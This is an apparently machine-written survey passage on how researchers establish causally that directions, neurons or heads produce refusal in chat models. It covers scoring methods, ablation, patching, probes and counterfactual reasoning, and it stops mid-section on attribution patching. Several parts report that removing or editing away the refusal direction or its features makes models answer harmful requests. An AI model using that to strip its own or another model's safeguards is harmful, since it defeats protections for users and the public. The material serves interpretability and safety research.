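# Standards of causal evidence for claims that a component implements refusal

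## Refusal, the parts of a language model and how refusal is scored

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks, usually because the request is harmful. Researchers who study the internals of chat models often report finding a direction, a neuron or an attention head that causes the model to refuse. These are causal claims, and the experiments behind them differ considerably in what they can support. Judging them requires some understanding of what these parts are and how researchers score refusal, which is harder to measure than it might seem.

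### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This stage doesn't treat harmful requests differently from other text. Developers then train the model further on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In preference training, developers reinforce the replies that raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer a refusal when the request is harmful. Neither method specifies where in the network refusal should happen. Training adjusts billions of numbers together to produce the right replies, so researchers have to work out afterwards how the trained network produces refusals.

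Much of the change from safety training is in the first few tokens of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the predictions of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models on harmful answers with those of their counterparts without safety training, and found a much larger gap over the first few tokens than over later ones. The paper also showed that a model without safety training can look safe if someone supplies the first words of a refusal and lets the model continue. The rest of the reply therefore depends heavily on openers such as "I cannot". This makes refusal convenient to study, since one can look at a single word, but it is also easy to trust that word too much.

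### From a request to the first word of a refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat model to write a letter, posing as the city council, that will trick a neighbour into paying a fake parking fine. Software wraps the request in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins, and cuts the text into tokens. Each token gets a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the beginning of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions:

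$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer, and $x_i'$ is the stream as it leaves.

The attention step moves information between positions through attention heads that work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from earlier positions and adds the result to the current one. In the example, a head at the last position might bring forward information from the tokens for "trick" and "fake". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. The learned weights that determine what a neuron responds to form a single row or column of a weight matrix, as do those that determine the vector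 it adds. A claim about refusal can be about such a weight row or about the neuron's activity.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If "I" has the highest probability, the reply begins with "I". The software appends that token and runs the computation again to get the next one. Repeating this a few times can produce the refusal "I can't help with that."

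In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied where a harmful request turns into a refusal, using 18 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after chat training. For every addition to the stream, they measured how well a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests using only that addition, and how far the addition tilted the stream toward words that open refusals. Harmfulness was easier to read from the attention additions, especially early ones, while the tilt toward refusal came mostly from MLP additions near the end of the network. Chat training strengthened the MLP tilt in all 18 pairs but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to read; the models already separated the two kinds of request before chat training. The tilt measure applies the model's final conversion step to intermediate states, so it could miss earlier work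 on refusal that this step does not pick up. Still, the result is a reason to distinguish a component that registers harm from one that produces the refusal.

### Components that are not physical parts

Heads and neurons are parts of the model that a researcher can list and test one by one. But Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units that causal studies use, that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that a head writes a whole vector, so its activity alone rarely shows what it does. Concepts may instead correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. The stream contains infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one takes labelled examples or an extra trained model, either of which can introduce its own errors.

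The best-known candidate in this field is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions $H$ and a set of harmless ones $B$, with 128 of each, recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

The vector $r$ is the average harmful state minus the average harmless state. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate for $r$. The chosen candidate was the one that best suppressed refusal when erased, provided that adding it induced refusal on harmless requests and erasing it barely changed the model's predictions on those requests.

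The formula picks up whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, which can include topic, tone and grammar as well as refusal. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) first fitted the direction using natural commands as harmful prompts and templated text as harmless ones. When they refitted it using naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect of removing it shrank to about a quarter of its former size, though it remained far larger than the effect of removing a random direction. Arditi and colleagues call "refusal direction" a functional description and acknowledge that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger".

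Sparse autoencoders offer another way to find directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used such features to compare different kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, searched two open models for sets of features whose removal makes the model comply with a request it had refused. A feature found this way is part of the autoencoder's description of the model, and the model itself may not use it.

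### Scoring a refusal

Every causal experiment on refusal needs a number that goes up or down. The cheapest comes from the first token alone. Let $R$ be a set of tokens that open refusals ("I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately") and $C$ a set that open compliant answers ("Sure", "Here"), and let $z_t$ be the logit of token $t$. Foo and Lee use the margin

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} \; - \; \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

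At $G = 0$ the two sets are equally likely. At $G = 3$ the refusal openers are about twenty times as likely as the compliance openers. Arditi and colleagues use a similar score that compares the refusal openers with all other tokens. Both scores are quick to compute because the model doesn't need to write a reply, and both show small shifts that a yes-or-no label would miss.

A reply's first token is, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) puts it, "a propensity, not a guarantee". When Foo and Lee compared the sign of their margin with labels based on the full reply, the two agreed on 81% of 180 items. Agreement was 97% where the margin was larger than 3 in either direction, but only 70% on replies written after an intervention, the case that matters most in a causal study. They also removed a direction in four audio models, and the margin fell by broadly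 similar amounts. This turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model and none in another. The difference may be partly because a model that starts with a large margin can lose much of it and still refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used a narrower score, the probability of the opener "I can't". That opener accounted for about 88% of refusals in its data, but the score separated refusals from compliance with an AUROC of only 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

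Keyword matching checks the finished text for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". The replies that such a list flags are usually refusals, but it misses many others. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models, and a keyword list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that phrase matching did worse on a smaller set of 50 replies, catching 36% of refusals. This bias is serious for causal work because an intervention that only made a model's refusals less formulaic would look, on a keyword score, like one that removed refusal.

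Safety classifiers are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and Llama Guard is the usual choice. They measure harmful content rather than refusal, so they would label a reply to a harmless question about yoga safe whether the model answered or declined. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the classifier usually understated unwarranted refusal in fine-tuned models, so it used string matching to measure that and the classifier to measure harmful compliance. Developers can also train a classifier to detect refusal itself, an option that *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists alongside keywords and judge models.

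A judge model is a general-purpose language model that labels replies according to written instructions. Its advantage is that the instructions can cover borderline cases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the requested material counts as compliance, an on-topic reply that omits the harmful specifics counts as refusal, and a request for clarification counts as ambiguous. Researchers who classified these cases differently would get a different refusal rate from the same experiment.

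The reliability of judges depends on the text they score. The fine-tuned judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* agreed with the human consensus nearly as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several judges of harmfulness against 6,642 human labels and found them on average only slightly better than chance. That sample was hard because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, most of them from jailbreak attacks. The two findings are compatible if judges do well on text that resembles their validation data and badly on distorted text. Intervening on a model's internals can easily distort its text, so agreement figures from ordinary replies cannot be assumed to carry over.

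### One reply, four scores

After some intervention, the model might answer the earlier request for the fake parking fine with, "I'm sorry, I can't help with fraud. That said, here is the letter," and then supply the letter. It might instead give sound advice on contesting a real fine without mentioning the request, or produce a page of broken text. The likely verdicts on these three replies are as follows.

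| Reply | First-token margin | Keyword match | Safety classifier | Judge of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't…", then the letter | Refusal | Refusal | Unsafe | Complied |
| "Here is how to contest a fine…" | Compliance | No refusal | Safe | Did not comply |
| "Here the the fine council of of…" | Compliance | No refusal | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

Real replies can also contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content, or neither. Arditi and colleagues show an edited model that opened with "As an AI language model, I cannot" and then outlined the forbidden plan. Another edited model, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. They therefore report a keyword score and a safety score together.

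Of the reply types, broken text poses the greatest risk to a causal claim. An intervention that destroys the model's ability to write also stops it from writing "I'm sorry", so a keyword score counts the damage as a successful removal of refusal. Judge models give only partial protection. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that they overrate the harm of "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. A separate coherence check tests whether the reply is intelligible and on topic. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) includes one in its labels, which have a category for irrelevant or nonsensical output beside complete, partial and no refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) had people rate coherence separately in a check of its judge, and both raters found 4 of 67 flagged replies incoherent.

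Other checks test the model as a whole. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, measure how well the altered model still predicts ordinary text and answers exam questions. Arditi and colleagues run similar tests and concede that every coherence measure they use is flawed. A model can pass an exam benchmark and still write nonsense in reply to harmful requests, so general tests do not replace reading the replies.

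### Why the location matters

Once they can score refusal, researchers intervene on components in three ways. In removal, or ablation, they take away a component's contribution and measure whether refusal fails. In swapping, or activation patching, they replace a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run and measure how the output changes. In amplification, they increase a component's activity to see whether refusal appears or strengthens.

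Weng and colleagues used their attention and MLP measurements to build a monitor that can flag a request before the model writes anything, and used it to decide when to insert a safety reminder. Across eight models, combining the two measurements gave fewer errors overall than using either alone. A monitor like this can work as long as the correlation it relies on holds, but a new kind of jailbreak may break it if the monitored signal does not cause refusal.

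Editing relies more directly on causation. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of several open models to suppress the refusal direction. This nearly eliminated refusal, with little change on most general benchmarks. A developer who wanted to strengthen refusal with a similar edit would need to know what else the edited component does.

Safety assurance requires the strongest evidence. Foo and Lee recommend that safety audits use interventions rather than rely only on reading activations, because in their main model harmfulness could be read almost perfectly at a point where removing the direction hardly changed the margin. A component may trigger refusal when researchers force it on but contribute little in ordinary use. In that case, a developer can't argue that the model will refuse dangerous requests because the component is present and active.

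## What it means to say that a component implements refusal

When researchers write that a direction or a neuron "implements" refusal, a reader could take them to be claiming any of the following:

- Refusal is decodable here: someone who reads the component's activity can predict whether the model will refuse.
- Changing the component changes refusal: some manipulation of it makes refusals more or less frequent.
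- The component is necessary: refusal fails when researchers remove it and leave the rest of the model as stated.
- The component is sufficient: setting it to some value is enough to produce refusal under the conditions tested.
- The component carries the effect in normal operation: when the model refuses an ordinary harmful request, the refusal comes about through this component.
- The component is the only mechanism: nothing else in the model does the same job.

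A few of these claims imply others. If a component is necessary or sufficient for refusal, then changing it changes refusal, and a sole mechanism would have to carry the effect in normal operation. But most of the inferences that seem natural are invalid, as a model with only four units can show.

### Two gates, a detector and a fluency unit

Let H be a harm detector that is on when a request is harmful and off otherwise. H feeds two gates, A and B, and each gate is on whenever H is on. The model refuses if at least one gate is on:

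$$A = H, \qquad B = H, \qquad \text{refuse} = A \lor B$$

A fourth unit, G, is on for every request. With G off, the model writes broken text whatever the gates do. The table shows the result of removing each unit during a harmful request and of forcing it on during a harmless one.

| Unit | Removed, harmful request | Forced on, harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| H | Complies | Refuses |
| A | Still refuses, through B | Refuses |
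| B | Still refuses, through A | Refuses |
| A and B together | Complies | Refuses |
| G | Broken text, which a keyword list counts as no refusal | No change, since G is already on |

In a model where either of two gates, A and B, is enough to produce refusal, removing A alone changes nothing, even though A is part of the mechanism. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would therefore rule out both gates. A's role appears only if the researcher removes B first and then A. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination and argues that the usual interventions systematically miss causes that are each enough alone. Real language models also contain such backups.

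The choice of score also affects whether removing a component reveals its contribution. Suppose the refusal margin starts at −2 and each of two gates adds 4 on a harmful request, giving a margin of 6. Removing gate A lowers the margin to 2. The model still refuses, so a yes-or-no label doesn't change even though A contributed to the margin.

H, by contrast, is necessary for refusal but only detects harm. If developers rewired the gates to attach a warning to a full answer, H would work exactly as before, but the model would never refuse. Showing that a component is necessary therefore doesn't establish whether it detects harm or produces the refusal, a distinction Weng and colleagues drew between attention and MLP additions.

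Removing G reduces the keyword score to zero, but G isn't specific to refusal. Running the same ablation on harmless requests would show this, because the text breaks down there too.

Decoding is no better at identifying the mechanism. H, A and B equal one another on every ordinary request, so a classifier can decode refusal equally well from any of them. The refusal score depends on G, but G never varies, so a classifier can decode nothing from it.

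If the connection from H to B is cut, forcing B on still makes the model refuse any request, but no ordinary request turns B on. B is then only a control handle, meaning that turning it on is sufficient for refusal but it plays no part in refusal during normal operation. A control handle may be enough for some purposes, but not for safety assurance.

Sufficiency has more than one definition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, calls a component sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Gate A does not meet this definition, because the model writes broken text when H, B and G are all off. Hardly any single component could meet it, since a model needs many other components to write a sentence at all. The review recommends a test that is much easier to pass, in which the researcher copies the component's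 activation from a run that contains the relevant information into a run that lacks it, and checks whether the behaviour occurs. A passes this test because G keeps working. Researchers who claim sufficiency therefore have to state what else was running. The same applies to claims of necessity, since A is necessary in a model that has already lost B.

### Pearl's ladder, applied to refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to refusal, where $y = 1$ means that the model refuses and $h$ is its internal representation at some layer.

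On the rung of association, the question is whether $h$ helps to predict refusal:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

If it does, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from this layer. They may not say that the layer computes refusal.

On the rung of intervention, researchers overwrite $h$ with a value $\tilde h$, let the rest of the computation run, and compare

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y).$$

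The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that the experimenter set, rather than one that arose by itself. A difference in refusal shows that intervening on the component changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the component is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks.

A counterfactual is about one run that has already happened. Suppose a jailbreak prompt $x_0$ produced the representation $h_0$ and a harmful answer $y_0$. Which change to the representation would have led to a refusal of that same prompt? The researcher looks for a $\tilde h$ such that

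$$y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = 1.$$

An answer holds only for that forward pass. Evidence from one rung of the ladder does not support claims on a higher rung. In the toy model, associational evidence cannot distinguish between H, A and B, and telling H from the gates requires interventions.

Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung. What a typical patching experiment establishes, in their notation, is that setting a group of components $S$ shifts the output on average over prompts:

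$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde h_S), x)\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Necessity concerns a specific input, and says that without $S$ the output would have been different:

$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

They argue that getting from one to the other requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: abduction, which infers the background factors from what actually happened; action, which changes the variable of interest; and prediction, which recomputes the outcome with those background factors held fixed. Standard activation patching, they say, performs only the action step.

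### When an ablation already answers the counterfactual

Abduction is hard in most sciences because the background factors are hidden. An epidemiologist can't rerun a patient's life without the exposure. A forward pass through a language model is different. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat the network as a causal model in which the prompt is the only background factor, and remark that "we know the causal model with complete certainty". Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, likewise notes that fixing the input and the intervention determines all the activations and the output.

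All three steps then become easy. Abduction means looking up the prompt, action means overwriting the component, and prediction means running the remaining layers. A researcher who ablates $S$ on prompt $x_0$ and compares the logits with those of the original run has computed $y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0)$ exactly. Joshi and colleagues illustrate abduction with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what about its internal state, beyond the recorded activations, determined the answer. The weights and the whole prompt determine it, so there is nothing further to infer. They also list as an open question when patching coincides with a true counterfactual. It seems that it always does for a single forward pass scored by its logits, given a stated replacement value.

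Their two formulas therefore differ mainly in averaging across prompts. An experiment that reports only the mean shift omits the result for each prompt, which can hide effects that cancel out. If an ablation turns ten refusals into compliance and ten compliant answers into refusals, the refusal rate doesn't change, even though the component was necessary for the first ten refusals.

A better summary already exists. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity for a cause $X$ and an outcome $Y$, where $Y_{x'}$ is the outcome that would have followed without the cause:

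$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true},\, Y = \text{true})$$

In medicine or in court, one can often only put bounds on this quantity. For a deterministic network, one can compute it by counting. Among requests on which the component was active and the model refused, it is the share on which removing the component ends the refusal. The probability of sufficiency is the share of cases with neither cause nor outcome in which adding the cause would produce the outcome. H scores 1 on both measures. A scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency. G scores 1 for necessity if responses are scored with a keyword list, and its sufficiency is undefined because G is never off.

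The equivalence fails when the model's output is sampled. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and that randomness is a second background factor. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.6 after an ablation. For any one refusal by the intact model, the chance that the ablation would have prevented it is between 33% and 44%, depending on how the random draws in the two runs are related. Drawing more samples from the two models cannot narrow that range. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, assume a particular relation between the draws. They model each choice of token as the largest sum of a logit and a random number, infer random numbers that fit the observed text, and reuse them in the altered model. With only two possible outcomes, this gives 33%. They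 acknowledge that other assumptions about the noise are possible. An experiment that always takes the most probable token, or that scores the first-token margin, avoids the problem.

A harder difficulty is what "without the component" means, and here Joshi and colleagues' demand to state what stays fixed is right. McGrath and colleagues define two effects of changing a unit $Z$ to $z'$ on an output $Y$ for a given prompt $u$:

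$$TE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$DE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

To measure the total effect $TE$, a researcher lets every later unit respond to the change. To measure the direct effect $DE$, the researcher holds all other units, $M$, at their values from the original run. Removing H has a large total effect because both gates switch off, but zero direct effect because the gates stay on. Whether H matters depends on which effect the researcher measures, and an ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

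One can also change the input instead of the network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) objects that setting a neuron to zero can create a state that no input produces, and instead changes the input until the neuron is inactive. In the toy model, the two readings give the sentence "had A been off, the model would have complied" opposite truth values. It is false if A is overwritten, because B still triggers the refusal. It is true if the input is changed, because A is off only for harmless requests, and H and B are off for those too. But on this second reading, the sentence would also be true of a unit that merely copied H and sent no output to other units. Bleher's own results also don't distinguish cause from effect. In a hand-built network that sorts points by quadrant, the method links the neuron for a quadrant with the earlier detectors that feed it, and the links run both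 ways. That is reasonable for finding neurons that encode something together, which is Bleher's aim, but overwriting is more useful for asking what causes a refusal.

Even a correct counterfactual doesn't show that a component is specific to refusal. The formula for necessity requires only that the output change, so a component can satisfy it if disabling that component produces broken text. Replacing "different output" with "no refusal" in the formula wouldn't help if the score counts broken text as no refusal.

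Joshi and colleagues are right that an average shift in refusal doesn't establish that a component is necessary, and that a claim of uniqueness also requires ruling out the alternatives. But they go too far in treating ablation as evidence from the wrong rung of the causal ladder. Ablation can settle whether a component is necessary for refusal on the prompts tested, provided the researcher says what replaced the component and how they scored the replies.

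### How often claims exceed the method

Joshi and colleagues measured how common such mismatches are by annotating 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording, and counted a gap if the wording was on the higher rung. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval about 44% to 63%). Most gaps were of one rung, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". About 12% of the claims were worded two rungs too high, such as a decoding result reported with the word "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

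A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of this coding under human oversight, and people helped check 43 of the claims against the original papers. The headline number varies considerably with the procedure. It fell to 47.0% when Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb. When the same model redid the work with a fixed prompt, it found gaps in 41.9% of claims, and other models found them in 34% to 66%. Seven models' agreement on the rung of a claim's wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which was below the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance.

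Some of the instability comes from the rules. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, while the paper's checklist for practitioners puts it on the bottom one. The two also treat interchange interventions, which swap part of one run's internal state into another, differently. The codebook counts "necessary" as one rung too high when the evidence is an ablation, so the total partly depends on the view of necessity that the previous section disputed. The paper also cites Arditi and colleagues as an example of causal language backed by purely associational evidence, although their case rests on erasing and adding the refusal direction. Even so, a large minority of claims, perhaps half, use words that a reader could take more strongly than the method allows. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

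### Stating what a causal claim assumes

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching doesn't activate dormant parallel pathways, and the metric reflects the behaviour of interest. In the toy model, treating A as the whole mechanism violates the first assumption because it leaves out B. Forcing B after cutting its input violates the second because it activates a dormant pathway. Removing G and counting stock phrases violates the third.

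They object that papers report a successful test, such as a large patching effect, in place of these conditions, and write that "validation is not identification". In an audit of ten well-known papers, one coder found no section devoted to identification assumptions. Six papers discussed the assumptions in part and four not at all. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without separating the two, three partly did so, and the other two, both critiques of method, kept them separate.

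A second audit covered 30 papers with two coders. It again found no dedicated section, and it found the substitution of metrics for assumptions in 19 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a permissive one. The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (again with 1 as perfect and 0 as chance), was uneven:

| What the coders judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Type of causal claim in the abstract | 0.56 |
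| Disclosure of assumptions | 0.26 |
| Presence of a test that could falsify the claim | 0.52 |
| Substitution of a metric for assumptions | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu read the low figure for disclosure as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could just as well reflect an unclear rubric. The bigger weakness is that the coders in this audit saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Lin and Liu's own proposal would put a section on assumptions in the body of a paper, where it belongs, so coders who read only abstracts were unlikely to find one. Lin and Liu call their finding of zero in 30 robust, but it adds little to the evidence from the ten papers whose main text somebody searched, and they chose those ten by hand. They accept that the audits can't estimate how common the problem is, and they base their case on the correct logical point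 that a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down.

Lin and Liu propose a norm with five parts. Authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a statement of what would count against it. They would also explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substance.

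A disclosure of this kind for gate A could be short. The researchers claim that forcing A on causes the model to refuse harmless requests. This assumes that doing so doesn't activate a normally inactive route and that the score tracks refusal. They checked the second assumption by reading the replies. The model still refused harmful requests when they removed A, so they claim that A is sufficient for refusal but not that it is necessary.

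## Evidence from activity and attribution scores

Researchers can test every unit in a four-unit model, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million weight rows, and any model has unlimited directions. They therefore score the candidates first and intervene only on the highest-scoring ones. The score may come from a component's activity, from a classifier trained on that activity, or from gradients. Computing it changes nothing inside the model, so a high score is only a reason to test a component.

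### Comparing activity

The simplest scores compare a component's activity under two conditions. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two versions for neurons. One compares a safety-trained model with the base model it came from. If $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on prompt $x$, and $H$ is a set of harmful prompts, the score is

$$S_n = \mathbb{E}_{x \in H}\,\big|\,a_n^{\text{safe}}(x) - a_n^{\text{base}}(x)\,\big|$$

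One activity score subtracts how often a neuron activates on harmless prompts from how often it activates on harmful ones. The refusal direction is the same kind of contrast, applied to the whole residual stream.

Like the refusal direction, these scores can reflect differences that are unrelated to refusal. Suppose the request for the fake parking fine activates a neuron that responds to official letters, and the neuron's only effect is to make the model's tone formal. If the harmful prompts include many scam letters and the harmless ones include few letters of any kind, the neuron will predict refusal well. The request causes both the neuron's activity and the refusal, so silencing the neuron would make the model's letters less formal but would not change its refusals.

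Harm detectors are harder to separate from refusal, because harm is usually why the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model's state along the harmfulness direction could make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing its judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions were separate in five model families. On a test set where the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, activity along either direction could predict refusal perfectly. Telling the directions apart requires prompts where the model answers a harmful request, as in a successful jailbreak, or refuses a harmless one.

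### What a probe reads

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from a model's internal activations. High accuracy shows that the label can be decoded from the activations, but the probe may be relying on something else that correlates with the label.

Probes trained to detect harmful requests often pick up on their wording instead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models and got accuracies above 98% on unseen prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. The probes did much worse on other datasets, and one trained on Llama 3.1 70B detected fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in two new collections. Wang and colleagues then made harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence structure, for example by turning a question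 about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly and labelled the rest malicious. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly.

A fairer test compares harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a person and one about killing a computer process. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on such prompts, so they do detect something beyond vocabulary. On a second set of prompts, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes were trained on base models but worked almost as well, sometimes better, on the chat models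 made from them. Much of this information is therefore present before chat training, as Weng and colleagues also found, which makes it a poor candidate for the mechanism that produces refusals.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also found that a probe could easily separate harmful from harmless prompts in every version of the model it tested, although the versions differed in how safe their replies were. The paper warns that the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the probe may be detecting the source rather than harmfulness.

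Decodability is also a poor guide to where a causal effect is located. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 100% at every layer of a model that handles text and images, although the causal effect was concentrated in a small part of the model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examined an image model trained to count objects. Near the end of the network, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the positions that contained objects, but swapping those positions' activations between images no longer changed the answer. In the middle of the network, swapping them did change the answer, even though a probe could barely read the count there. Shortlisting components by probe accuracy would therefore have favored those with no effect on the answer over those that affected it.

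### Why a more accurate probe can point the wrong way

Researchers often take a probe's weights as a direction and treat that direction as the model's representation of the concept. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show mathematically why this can fail. Take a probe that predicts a number $f$ by linear regression from $n$ examples. Along each principal direction $v$ of the activations (the independent axes along which they vary), it assigns the weight

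$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$ and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Even when $v$ is unrelated to $f$, the covariance in a finite sample is rarely exactly zero. Its typical size is $\sigma_v \sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, so without a penalty the weight is about

$$|w| \sim \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_v\sqrt{n}}$$

The smaller the variance along a direction, the larger the weight it gets by chance. If activations vary a hundred times less along one irrelevant direction than along another, the first typically gets a hundred times the weight. A penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator away from zero.

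Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with people's birth years. They took the component of the model's state along the probe's direction from a run about one person and inserted it into a run about another. With the unpenalised probe, the model's answers were as far from the inserted year as with no intervention. A penalised probe fitted its data less well but roughly halved that error. Testing on held-out names would have exposed the bad probe in this experiment, but in a small transformer the unpenalised probe also predicted held-out data better, and intervening along its direction still had no effect. The theory covers regression on continuous values, whereas most probes, including those for refusal, are classifiers. There is some evidence of a similar problem with refusal, though. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a cosine of only 0.46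 (about 63 degrees) between a probe's refusal direction and the difference of means, so the refusal direction depended heavily on how the researchers computed it.

Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, many of the features that make it up may not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The replies remained valid in all three cases.

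Some researchers therefore use probes only for screening. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) used a probe to shortlist about a thousand neurons, then tested each by patching and compared its effect with those of 300 control neurons. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) had only correlational evidence for its probe and made no claim about mechanism.

### Attribution scores

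Attribution scores aim to estimate what an intervention would do without performing it. To test a thousand components by activation patching, a researcher needs a thousand altered runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how fast the output score $Y$ changes as each activation $f_i$ changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two runs gives the estimate:

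$$A_i = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{clean}} - f_i^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

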